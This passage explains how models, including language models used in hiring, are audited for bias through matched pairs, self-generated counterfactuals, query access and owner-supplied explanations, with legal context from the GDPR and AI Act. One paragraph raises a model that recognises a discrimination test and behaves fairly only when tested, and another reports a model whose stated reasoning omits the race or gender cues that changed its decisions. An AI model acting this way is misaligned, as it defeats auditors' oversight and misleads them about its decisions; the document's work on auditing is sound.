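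The effect of the candidate's name depends on the rest of the prompt, which would be called an interaction in a tabular model. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it. The models' written reasoning didn't explain the gaps either. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

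Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, examined how much of an apparent gender effect comes from wording. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

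Keita and colleagues separated the causes by varying the descriptions independently of the name, title and pronouns for 300 résumés and four models. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. Where this second effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap. An auditor who compared only the complete versions would have attributed the whole gap to gender.

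The direction of these results also seems to conflict with the preference for women that Gao and colleagues found. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) likewise reports that five models preferred women when assessing Japanese résumés, and identifies the name as the main source. The studies used different models and cues, and a salary estimate is a different output from an interview decision. A matched pair therefore measures how particular words affect one output in one prompt, and a general statement about a model's bias requires many prompts.

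### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

A language model can also describe its own counterfactuals. If it predicts that a patient has heart disease, a doctor might ask what would have to be different for it to predict no heart disease, and the answer might be that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. This takes one question instead of a search, but the answer is only the model's prediction of its own behaviour.

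Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such replies on tasks small enough to check completely. The models predicted whether

- a person earns more than $50,000, from age and education (1,920 possible cases);
- a house costs more than $1.5 million, from its area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 cases);
- a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 cases).

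The researchers wrote every possible case as a short text and recorded each model's prediction for it. This gave them each model's complete decision boundary, so they could look up the nearest counterfactual for any case. The predictions didn't have to be right, because the question was only what the model would have answered.

Next, they showed the model each case with its prediction and asked it to revise the case so that its answer would change. They checked validity using the model's prediction for the revised case from a separate conversation, because in the same conversation its earlier answer might have influenced the new one.

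They measured proximity with Gower's distance, which Dandl and colleagues also use. For these datasets it is

d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ,

where p is the number of features and rangeₖ is the range of feature k. Education levels count as ranks. Areas run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so making a house 500 square feet smaller is a distance of (500/9,500)/4 = 0.013. Removing one bedroom, on a scale from one to five, is a distance of (1/4)/4 = 0.063. The excess distance is the distance to the model's counterfactual minus the distance to the nearest one. An excess of 0.1 means that the change was too large by a tenth of the greatest distance possible in the dataset.

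The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each received two kinds of request, one for any revision that would change the answer and one for the smallest such revision. The second kind included an explanation of Gower's distance. The table gives averages over all seven.

| Dataset and request | Valid | Excess distance of valid answers | Exactly the nearest counterfactual |
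| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, any change | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income, smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices, any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices, smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease, any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease, smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When the models were not asked for a small change, they nearly always gave valid counterfactuals, but these were far from the original case. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an answer is little help in finding where the decision switches.

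When Mayne and colleagues asked language models for the smallest change that would alter their prediction, most of the proposed changes left the prediction the same. Averaged over all models and datasets, 14.9% of answers were exactly the nearest counterfactual, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. The answers that did alter the prediction were very close to the nearest counterfactual, partly because of selection. A model that always makes a tiny change will succeed only on cases that were already near the decision boundary.

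### Possible reasons for the failures

Mayne and colleagues checked several explanations other than poor self-prediction. The wording of the request did not explain the results, since Llama 3.3 70B behaved much the same with 20 versions of each request. Its results were also similar with three other distance measures, and all the models gave similar results at a temperature of 1.

An unstable decision boundary does not seem to explain most of the failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways and asked Llama 3.3 70B for new predictions at temperature 1. The predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. They tested only one model and one dataset, but the effect would have to be much larger elsewhere to explain the failures.

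The models might also have been unable to calculate the distance. When asked to pick which of four houses was nearest to a given one, the models without extended reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which may explain some of their failures. But the two DeepSeek models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%, and they still failed at the main task.

The remaining explanation is that the models predict their own answers badly. Mayne and colleagues found no attempt at self-prediction in 30 reasoning texts from the larger DeepSeek model. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive, as if someone else were going to judge the revised house. They then gave it a six-step plan that included proposing at least five candidates and predicting its own answer to each. Validity on the house data rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance also increased.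 Encouraging the model to predict its own answers was not enough because the predictions were often wrong.

### Evidence from newer models

The 2025 scores are for models that developers have since replaced. Later studies test related abilities in newer models but don't repeat the search for the nearest counterfactual on the three datasets. In the closest of these studies, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, including whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer and what edit would change it.

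In one example, a school arithmetic problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that the dataset records Alex's weight as 497 pounds instead of the correct 498. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. When asked beforehand, all three models predicted that the note would not change their answer. Only Opus 4.7's prediction held in most of its attempts.

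Zeng and colleagues score a model's predictions about its own answers by how much they improve on a simple rule that ignores the individual question. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but requires no self-knowledge. On a scale where 0 means no better than the simple rule, the best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147. This ranking used only one answer per prompt to establish a model's actual behavior. For some reasoning models that answer was random, so even perfect self-prediction could not have earned a perfect score.

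*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can predict how often they will, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at only 0.24 with their behaviour. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. The frontier models were no better than the smaller ones at identifying what was particular to themselves.

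Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit film reviews and short pairs of sentences so that the model's own classification would change. Validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. They measured how much of the original text remained but could not identify the smallest possible edit, because there are too many possible texts. When they had the models first name the words behind their decision, the edits became smaller but less often valid, a trade-off similar to the one Mayne and colleagues found.

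The 2026 models tested are therefore still weak at predicting their own behaviour, but these studies do not show how often GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 would find the nearest counterfactual on the income data. Training can help. Zeng and colleagues improved three open models by rewarding correct answers about their own behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues found that training on the measured effects of prompt edits carried over to new kinds of prompts. However, in some of Zeng and colleagues' tests, a different model could predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself could, so the improvement may come from learning how language models generally behave.

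*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes letting a model submit the changed prompt to a fresh copy of itself, so that the answer it reports is observed rather than guessed. Search methods for tabular models also establish validity by querying the model with the changed input. Anyone with query access can test a changed prompt this way without asking the model to explain itself.

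### Test prompts and real prompts

All these methods depend on a model responding to a test prompt as it would to a real one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguish internally between test prompts and ordinary ones, although research cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) suggests that a model's behaviour differs only to a limited extent when it remarks on being tested. The two prompts in a matched pair usually look equally artificial, so recognising the test need not favour either candidate. But a model that recognises a discrimination test might treat both candidates alike in the test and differently in real use. This may partly explain why Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps with more realistic prompts, although they did not test this explanation. An auditor can reduce the risk by taking prompts from the system's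 actual use and changing only the fact in question.

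## Auditing a model by querying it directly

Matched pairs work on any model that an auditor can query, not only on language models. For example, if an auditor chooses the inputs and a bank answers every query truthfully, the auditor can use matched pairs to test whether the bank's model uses a feature such as sex or postcode.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) formulates this as a mathematical problem. A matched pair is responsive if the model gives its two inputs different predictions, and feature sensitivity is the share of matched pairs that are responsive. The paper's examples include a model that detects lung cancer on X-rays and may have learned to rely on pen marks, and a lending model that uses home postcodes, which may stand in for race.

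A property is testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must also have the property to the same degree. Feature sensitivity is testable because whether a pair of inputs is responsive depends only on the model's two outputs. Whether a bank removed a former customer's records from its training data is not testable. A model trained with those records and one trained without them could make identical decisions, in which case an auditor could not tell them apart with any number of queries.

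### How many random pairs an auditor needs

The simplest audit submits random pairs until one of them is responsive. If a share ε of all pairs is responsive, a single random pair fails to show it with probability 1 − ε, and n independent pairs all fail with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep this probability at or below δ, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 pairs, or 598 queries.

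| Share of responsive pairs | Pairs for a 95% chance of finding one | Pairs for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for 5.8% of input pairs, so testing 51 pairs would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 50% more pairs, while finding an effect that is ten times rarer would take about ten times as many.

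If a deterministic model gives different decisions for two inputs that differ only in one feature, it uses that feature, but failing to find such a pair doesn't prove that it ignores the feature. If an auditor tests 299 random pairs and the decision never changes, the auditor can reject, at the 95% confidence level, the hypothesis that it would change in 1% or more of all pairs. The true share may still be just under 1%, which for a million applicants would mean almost 10,000 decisions that depend on the feature.

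Random pairs can miss an effect confined to a small group. Suppose the model considers sex only for self-employed applicants under 25, who make up 0.5% of all applicants, and that changing the sex of any of them changes the decision. The chance that 299 random pairs miss this is 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%. An auditor who suspected the problem could find it with one pair from that group. The auditor could also choose applicants close to the approval threshold, where small effects change decisions. A responsive pair found by targeting applicants is equally good proof that the model uses sex, but the share of responsive pairs no longer estimates the share among all applicants.

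### When one counterfactual is enough

Random testing requires no knowledge of how the model works. Yadav and colleagues prove that one query is enough if the auditor knows the model is a linear classifier and receives the nearest counterfactual along with the decision.

The proof uses the earlier formula for the smallest Euclidean change that reaches the decision boundary, (m/‖w‖²) · w. This change is parallel to the weights, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. The nearest counterfactual doesn't change features with zero weight, because changing them would add distance without affecting the score. It changes every other feature, even if only slightly.

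Suppose the bank adds half a point for each year that applicants have lived at their current address:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 0.5 × years.

An applicant who has just moved, with an income of 40,000 euros and three missed payments, scores −1. The nearest point on the boundary has an income 0.91 units higher, 1.36 fewer missed payments and 0.23 more years at the address. These changes are in the ratio 2 : −3 : 0.5, the same as the weights, so the auditor knows that the model uses years at the address. The auditor still doesn't know the size of the weights, but doesn't need to.

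The result fails if any of its conditions is not met. Under the L1 distance, the nearest counterfactual in the original loan example changed only missed payments, and an auditor who applied the same rule would have wrongly concluded that the bank ignores income. The proof also assumes that every feature can take any value. If race can only be 0 or 1, the nearest permitted counterfactual may leave race unchanged even though its weight isn't zero.

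A nonlinear model can use a feature for some inputs and not others. If a bank's model uses sex only for loans above 100,000 euros, the nearest counterfactual for a small loan may well leave sex unchanged. The auditor also has to trust that the counterfactual is the nearest one, because an unnecessary change in the feature of interest would produce a false alarm.

Even a correct "yes" may have little practical importance, because any nonzero weight, however small, produces one. If the bank reveals scores as well as decisions, an auditor who knows that the model is linear can get the answer without a counterfactual, by submitting two applications that differ only in the feature of interest. The difference between their scores also shows how much the feature matters.

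### Anchors and decision paths

Other kinds of explanation, such as anchors and decision paths, help less in the worst case. An anchor is a region around a case within which the model always or nearly always makes the same decision, such as "income between 35,000 and 45,000 euros and two or three missed payments". A decision path lists the tests that a decision tree applied to a case to reach its answer.

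| What the auditor receives with each decision | Type of model | Queries needed in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Any | About (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) pairs |
| Nearest counterfactual | Linear | 1 |
| Anchor | Linear | On the order of d × log(1/ε), for d features |
| Decision path | Decision tree | On the order of the number of nodes |

The bound for anchors is about the same as the bound for learning a linear classifier from its decisions alone. A truthful anchor can be useless. For example, if the decision boundary passes through the origin, the anchor might contain only positive multiples of the case. Every linear classifier with such a boundary gives all those points the same label, so the anchor rules out no classifiers that the decision had not already ruled out.

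More typical anchors did better in an experiment by Yadav and colleagues. They drew a box around each query and used up to 30 points from it as extra labelled examples, which required no further queries. On data about adult incomes, they estimated the model's weights more accurately with the anchors than without them, using less than half as many queries.

With decision paths, the auditor looks for the feature on each path. If it isn't there, the auditor changes another feature to reach a different branch. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs on trees with a maximum depth of 15.

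| Dataset and feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with decision paths | Queries with random testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All these trees contained the feature, so the figures measure how quickly an auditor can find it. To establish that a tree doesn't contain it, an auditor would have to check every path. Finding the feature on a path doesn't quite prove that it changes decisions, because a tree can split on sex and still reach the same decision on both sides.

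Yadav and colleagues also describe a general strategy for auditing a model known to belong to a finite list of candidates. The auditor keeps track of which candidates fit all the answers so far, and chooses the query that eliminates the most candidates in the worst case. The audit can stop once all remaining candidates lead to the same verdict, so it never needs more information than learning the model exactly would, and often needs less.

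### What a counterfactual shows about race

Wachter and colleagues point out that, with the distance measures they use, a nearest counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but race may still matter when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The law-school example illustrated this asymmetry.

Suppose the bank uses its original formula but subtracts one point from the score of everyone in group B. An applicant from this group with an income of 40,000 euros and one missed payment scores 8 − 3 − 1 = 4, so the bank refuses the loan. The same application from group A would score 5 and succeed. If a 10,000-euro change in income and a change of group each count as one unit of distance, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 45,000 euros, which is half a unit away. The explanation therefore leaves out the applicant's group, even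 though the applicant would have got the loan in group A.

A matched pair would reveal the dependence at once, because only the group would differ. The auditor can also use this test to check a counterfactual that changes race along with other features, by restoring the original race, keeping the other changes and resubmitting the application. If the decision switches back, the two applications form a responsive pair, which proves that the decision depends on race. If it doesn't, the change of race was unnecessary and the search had not found the nearest counterfactual.

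Proving that race affects a decision does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Wachter and colleagues note that some circumstances may justify using a protected attribute. Whether they do is a legal question that querying the model cannot answer.

### When the model never sees race

A model can treat groups differently without having race as an input. Suppose another bank ignores race but subtracts two points from the score of everyone who lives in the south of a city. Suppose also that every applicant earns 45,000 euros and has one missed payment. Applicants score 9 − 3 = 6 in the north and 4 in the south, so the bank approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south.

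| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants in the north | 80 | 30 |
| Applicants in the south | 20 | 70 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 30% |
| Decisions that change with race alone | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions that change with postcode alone | 100 | 100 |

The model does not use the race field, so the ICE curve for race is flat for every applicant, the feature sensitivity for race is exactly zero, and no counterfactual explanation will include race. Yet the bank approves group A more than twice as often as group B, because postcode acts as a proxy for race.

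The ICE curves for postcode show the penalty, but they look the same for both groups. To see whom the penalty affects, the auditor has to know where each group's members live. Moving to the north would win approval for 70% of group B but only 20% of group A. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that compare counterfactuals between groups in this way, including one that detects proxies using the easiest route to a favourable decision.

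British car insurance shows how hard proxies are to interpret. In 2021, the charity Citizens Advice commissioned mystery shoppers to collect quotes for postcodes with different ethnic compositions. The quotes differed between areas, but not significantly between customers with different names. The University of Bristol's *Driving up costs* (2024) likewise reports quotes about £180 higher in more ethnically diverse areas, even among areas broadly comparable in crime, collisions and deprivation.

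Such comparisons show that location affects the price, but not why. BBC News withdrew an article on the same subject because it did not make clear enough that the cause of the higher premiums was unknown. Areas that look alike on broad measures may still differ in the risks insurers face.

Barakov, Barrett and colleagues at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had better data. They analysed 6.1 million policies in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. Insurers had told the regulator that they neither collect data on ethnicity nor use it to set prices, but average premiums rose with the share of residents from ethnic minorities. In Luton, where minorities make up 43% of the population, the difference was almost £300. It fell to £28 on a premium of £627 after the researchers adjusted for the insurers' expected claims costs, the customer's age and several other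 factors.

Adjusting for expected claims costs could hide a bias in the insurers' own estimates. But the claims insurers actually paid were also generally higher in these areas, so such a bias is less likely to explain most of the gap. Barakov and colleagues couldn't explain the remaining £28 because they didn't have the full pricing algorithms or all the risk factors. Queries that changed only the postcode would have shown how much each insurer charges for location, but not whether the charge matches the risk.

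Proxies have also led to legal action. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the student lender Earnest's use of the "Cohort Default Rate" led to disparate outcomes. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), lawyers who summarised the case, describe this variable as the average rate of loan defaults associated with particular colleges, and report that the alleged harm was to Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to a $2.5 million settlement and to stop using the variable.

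### From individual cases to rates

A few responsive pairs show that a model can treat people differently, but not how often it does. People who complain to an auditor are not a random sample of applicants, and a search designed to find problems will find them more often than they occur among applicants. If 12 of 400 randomly chosen pairs are responsive, the auditor can estimate a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 4.7%. The auditor could not estimate that rate from the same 12 cases if they had been found by searching near the threshold.

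Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do. Group statistics include the effects of all proxies, even those the auditor hasn't thought of. But they also reflect differences between the groups in income and other relevant features, and they don't show which feature produces a gap. ICE curves can separate the features' effects if the curves come from a representative sample.

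In the postcode example, the auditor could move every applicant to the north and query the model again. Both groups would then have a 100% approval rate, so the whole gap comes from the postcode penalty. If a gap had remained, other features would account for it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) introduces a related test that uses population data to check whether a ranking still depends on protected attributes after accounting for the features relevant to the task. The paper separates this direct influence from influence that passes through those features.

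*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) shows that a model can give two groups very different rates of favourable predictions even when changing the group label alters few individual decisions. Barach trained a model on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants that records whether they reoffended, and included race as an input. For every case in the test data, he queried the model once with the defendant's actual race and once with race set to white. The decision changed in only 2.7% of cases, but the rate of favourable predictions for Black defendants was 0.645 times the rate for white defendants.

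Correcting all the changed decisions raised this ratio only to 0.703. American regulators' "four-fifths rule" for hiring treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, so the model would have failed that standard before and after the correction. Most of the gap came through other inputs, including age and previous offences. Queries about race alone can't show whether those inputs are legitimate grounds for the prediction or proxies for race.

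Barach argues that the average effect of protected attributes on individual scores reproduces the disparity between groups. The direction matches in his two datasets, but the size doesn't. In the adult income data, the average shift for men was 15.4 points above that for women, and their rates of favourable predictions differed by 17 percentage points. On COMPAS, the shifts differed by only 1.2 points, but the rates differed by 27 percentage points.

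### An audit of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In March 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an audit of a machine-learning model that Rotterdam had used from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The audit combined group statistics with what were, in effect, ICE curves. The version of the model the journalists examined summed the outputs of 500 decision trees and used 315 features, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments. Each year, the city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 in all.

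The journalists obtained the model, its code and the training data, which the city had disclosed by accident. They first compared the scores of actual groups, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. This gave a two-point ICE curve for each person. They did the same for all 315 features, making more copies for features with more than two values.

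| Feature | Comparison of actual groups | Same people with only this feature changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Women's average score is 0.01 higher | Women's average score is almost 0.02 higher |
| Parenthood | Parents are over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7 | Parents of one child are over-represented by a factor of 1.09 |
| Dutch language requirement | People who haven't passed are almost twice as likely to be in the high-risk group | They are more than 1.5 times as likely |

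The curves showed that the plain comparison of group statistics understated the effect of gender, because other features partly offset it. The comparison also made the effect of parenthood itself look much larger than it was, because much of parents' over-representation came from features associated with having children, such as past relationships.

About 20 features recorded some aspect of language, so varying one at a time would have understated their combined effect. When the journalists changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already found that selecting people by language amounts to indirect discrimination by origin.

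The audit had gaps that more queries could not have filled. The journalists didn't know which people had committed fraud, so they couldn't compare the model's accuracy between groups. Some of the altered records described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The training data were also unrepresentative, with only 52 people under 27 when a representative sample would have contained about 880. Results from synthetic data were mostly similar, but the journalists had modelled those data on the same records.

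Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. Although the journalists had the model itself, their main test needed only its outputs. An outsider with query access could have run the same test, but would have needed thousands of realistic records to submit.

### Finding features that nobody has listed

Rotterdam's model had a fixed list of inputs to vary, but an image classifier has only pixels. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to find which visible features affected the outputs of five skin lesion classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each photograph, a generative model produced two similar images, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists then independently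 recorded the differences, without knowing which image was which.

The classifiers responded to pigmentation patterns that dermatologists use, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A pair of images often differed in several ways, so the researchers had to examine thousands of images to find consistent patterns. They excluded images that had visible flaws or did not change the classifier's output. The counts therefore show which features tend to change a classifier's output, but not how many real patients would get a different result because of the lighting in a photograph.

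## Auditing a model through explanations its owner supplies

Someone who depends on a company's own explanations cannot choose which inputs to test, as an auditor with query access can. If an applicant asks a bank why it refused a loan, the bank searches for counterfactuals, selects one of the many valid ones and sends it. The explanation may be true and still leave out what the applicant or a regulator most needs to know.

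### Legal duties to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, for example when the person consents. When such a decision is made, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

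The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that later handled the dispute, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

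An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Both counterfactual explanations and ICE curves fit this description.

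This suggestion to the Vienna court does not create a general duty to provide counterfactuals, and it leaves open which of several true counterfactuals the company should report.

The words "actually applied" exclude an explanation of some other calculation. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the customer received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, the Austrian courts must still decide the dispute, but the interpretation binds other national courts facing a similar issue.

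The EU's AI Act contains a second right. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk, European Commission) lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

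It is unclear when people can start to rely on Article 86, because it formally applies but the rules defining the high-risk category it refers to do not yet apply. The act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act a few days earlier, did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties attached to them. For Annex III systems, those rules and duties now apply from 2 December 2027.

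Another amended provision may delay the right further. The act will cover high-risk systems introduced before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A bank with an existing scoring system could use both provisions to argue that it does not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still owe one under the GDPR for a fully automated refusal.

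Both laws may become clearer or change again. In *AI Act*, a law firm's overview published in August, Kowalski (2026) expected the Commission's final guidelines on high-risk systems by the end of the year. At the time, the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, also calls for guidelines on Article 86. It recommends that companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and promptly give their reasons if they think they owe no explanation. It also argues that an explanation should give consumers enough information to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain to a regulator. This would make explanations more useful, but it relies on companies to disclose evidence of their own possible breaches.

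In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Lenders can send the reasons automatically or tell applicants that they may ask for them. The reasons don't have to be counterfactuals. An applicant who is told "too many missed payments" has a specific reason, but doesn't learn how many would have been acceptable, or whether a higher income would have made up for them.

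### A definition of cherry-picking

None of these laws specifies how a company should choose among several true explanations. James Hinns and colleagues examine that choice in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. In their opening example, a lender named Bob rejects Alice's loan application. He tells her she would have succeeded if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked two more years. She would also have succeeded if she had identified as male. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, so by his own rule he should have given her the second explanation.

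The definition has three ingredients: the models considered, the methods used to generate explanations, and a criterion for ranking the results. The admissible explanations for a case x are

E(x) = all results A(f, x), for every model f and every method A considered.

An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked member of E(x). Each random seed counts as a separate method, so that every method returns exactly one result. A fixed rule breaks ties.

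Suppose the bank ranks the three valid candidates from the earlier loan table by L1 distance. Candidate B, with one missed payment, comes first. If the bank instead reports A, which changes only income, or C, it is cherry-picking.

The bank's motive doesn't affect whether it is cherry-picking. If its declared criterion was distance alone, reporting A because the applicant can't erase missed payments is still cherry-picking. If its declared procedure never changes missed payments, however, the bank can report A without cherry-picking, and the applicant won't learn that missed payments mattered. The definition rests on the assumption that the declared procedure is sound. It also doesn't cover explanations that none of the methods found, so a bank with a poor search program may honestly report a distant counterfactual.

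### What auditors can detect

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full procedural | The declared models, methods, criterion, code and seeds | Whether each explanation ranks first under the declared procedure |
| Partial procedural | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds, or a private model that only answers queries | Whether the explanations are consistent with the known parts |
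| Explanation-only | Only the explanations | Very little, unless the company has also made claims about its model |

Even with full access, an auditor can rerun the procedure the company declares but can't see whether the company considered other explanations and left them out. The auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one admissible explanation that ranks above the reported one, but ruling out cherry-picking requires checking every admissible explanation.

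Hinns and colleagues tested the full-access case with a random forest trained on the adult income data. They generated ten counterfactuals per person by running DiCE's random search with ten seeds. A simulated provider avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor compared the provider's choices with the best of the ten under the declared criterion.

The result depended on that criterion. The auditor found discrepancies within the first 10 cases when it was the Euclidean distance from the original case, but none in the first 10 when it was the number of features changed. In 8 of the first 100 cases, the provider's explanation was worse than the best available one.

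If 8% of all cases show a discrepancy, an auditor who checks 10 cases at random has a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of finding no discrepancies. The auditor would need to check 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The provider's preference may have affected the explanation in more than these 8 cases. Many counterfactuals change the same number of features, so the provider could sometimes replace one with another that scored equally well. Distances rarely tie, so they gave the auditor a sharper test. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign that the criterion is too coarse. An auditor should therefore check how often the declared criterion separates the candidates before relying on a clean result.

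With partial access, chance variation becomes a bigger problem. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE's random search with 50 seeds for training the model and 50 for generating the counterfactuals. They did this once with all features free to change and once with the sensitive features excluded, for 200 runs in total, each explaining the same 500 cases. In 25 of the 100 matched comparisons, the run that excluded sensitive features changed fewer features on average, and so looked better by that measure.

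This can happen because the search first tries changing one feature, then two, and so on, and stops at the first valid result. Permitting fewer features can lead it to a small change it would otherwise have missed. In the other comparisons, excluding the features generally made the explanations less sparse, so selection had an effect on average. But an auditor without the seeds usually sees only one set of explanations, and can't tell whether a slightly high average comes from selection or from an unlucky seed. Distance and plausibility also varied with the seed, and switching to another version of DiCE changed the results even more.

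These experiments mainly cover one dataset and one family of search methods. They also compare general measures of quality, which are an indirect way to look for missing features. An auditor could instead count how often the explanations change sex or marital status. If none of 500 explanations changes either one, even though the declared method allows it, that deserves an investigation. Many methods for giving advice exclude those features because people can't easily change them, and the count is less informative for such methods.

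An auditor who sees only the owner's explanations has almost nothing to compare them with, and cannot verify that a single explanation from a remote service is truthful. For comparison, applicants might pool the letters they received, or journalists might collect them. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if the models, methods and ranking criterion are all unrestricted, because any explanation is then admissible and nobody can rule out a better one.

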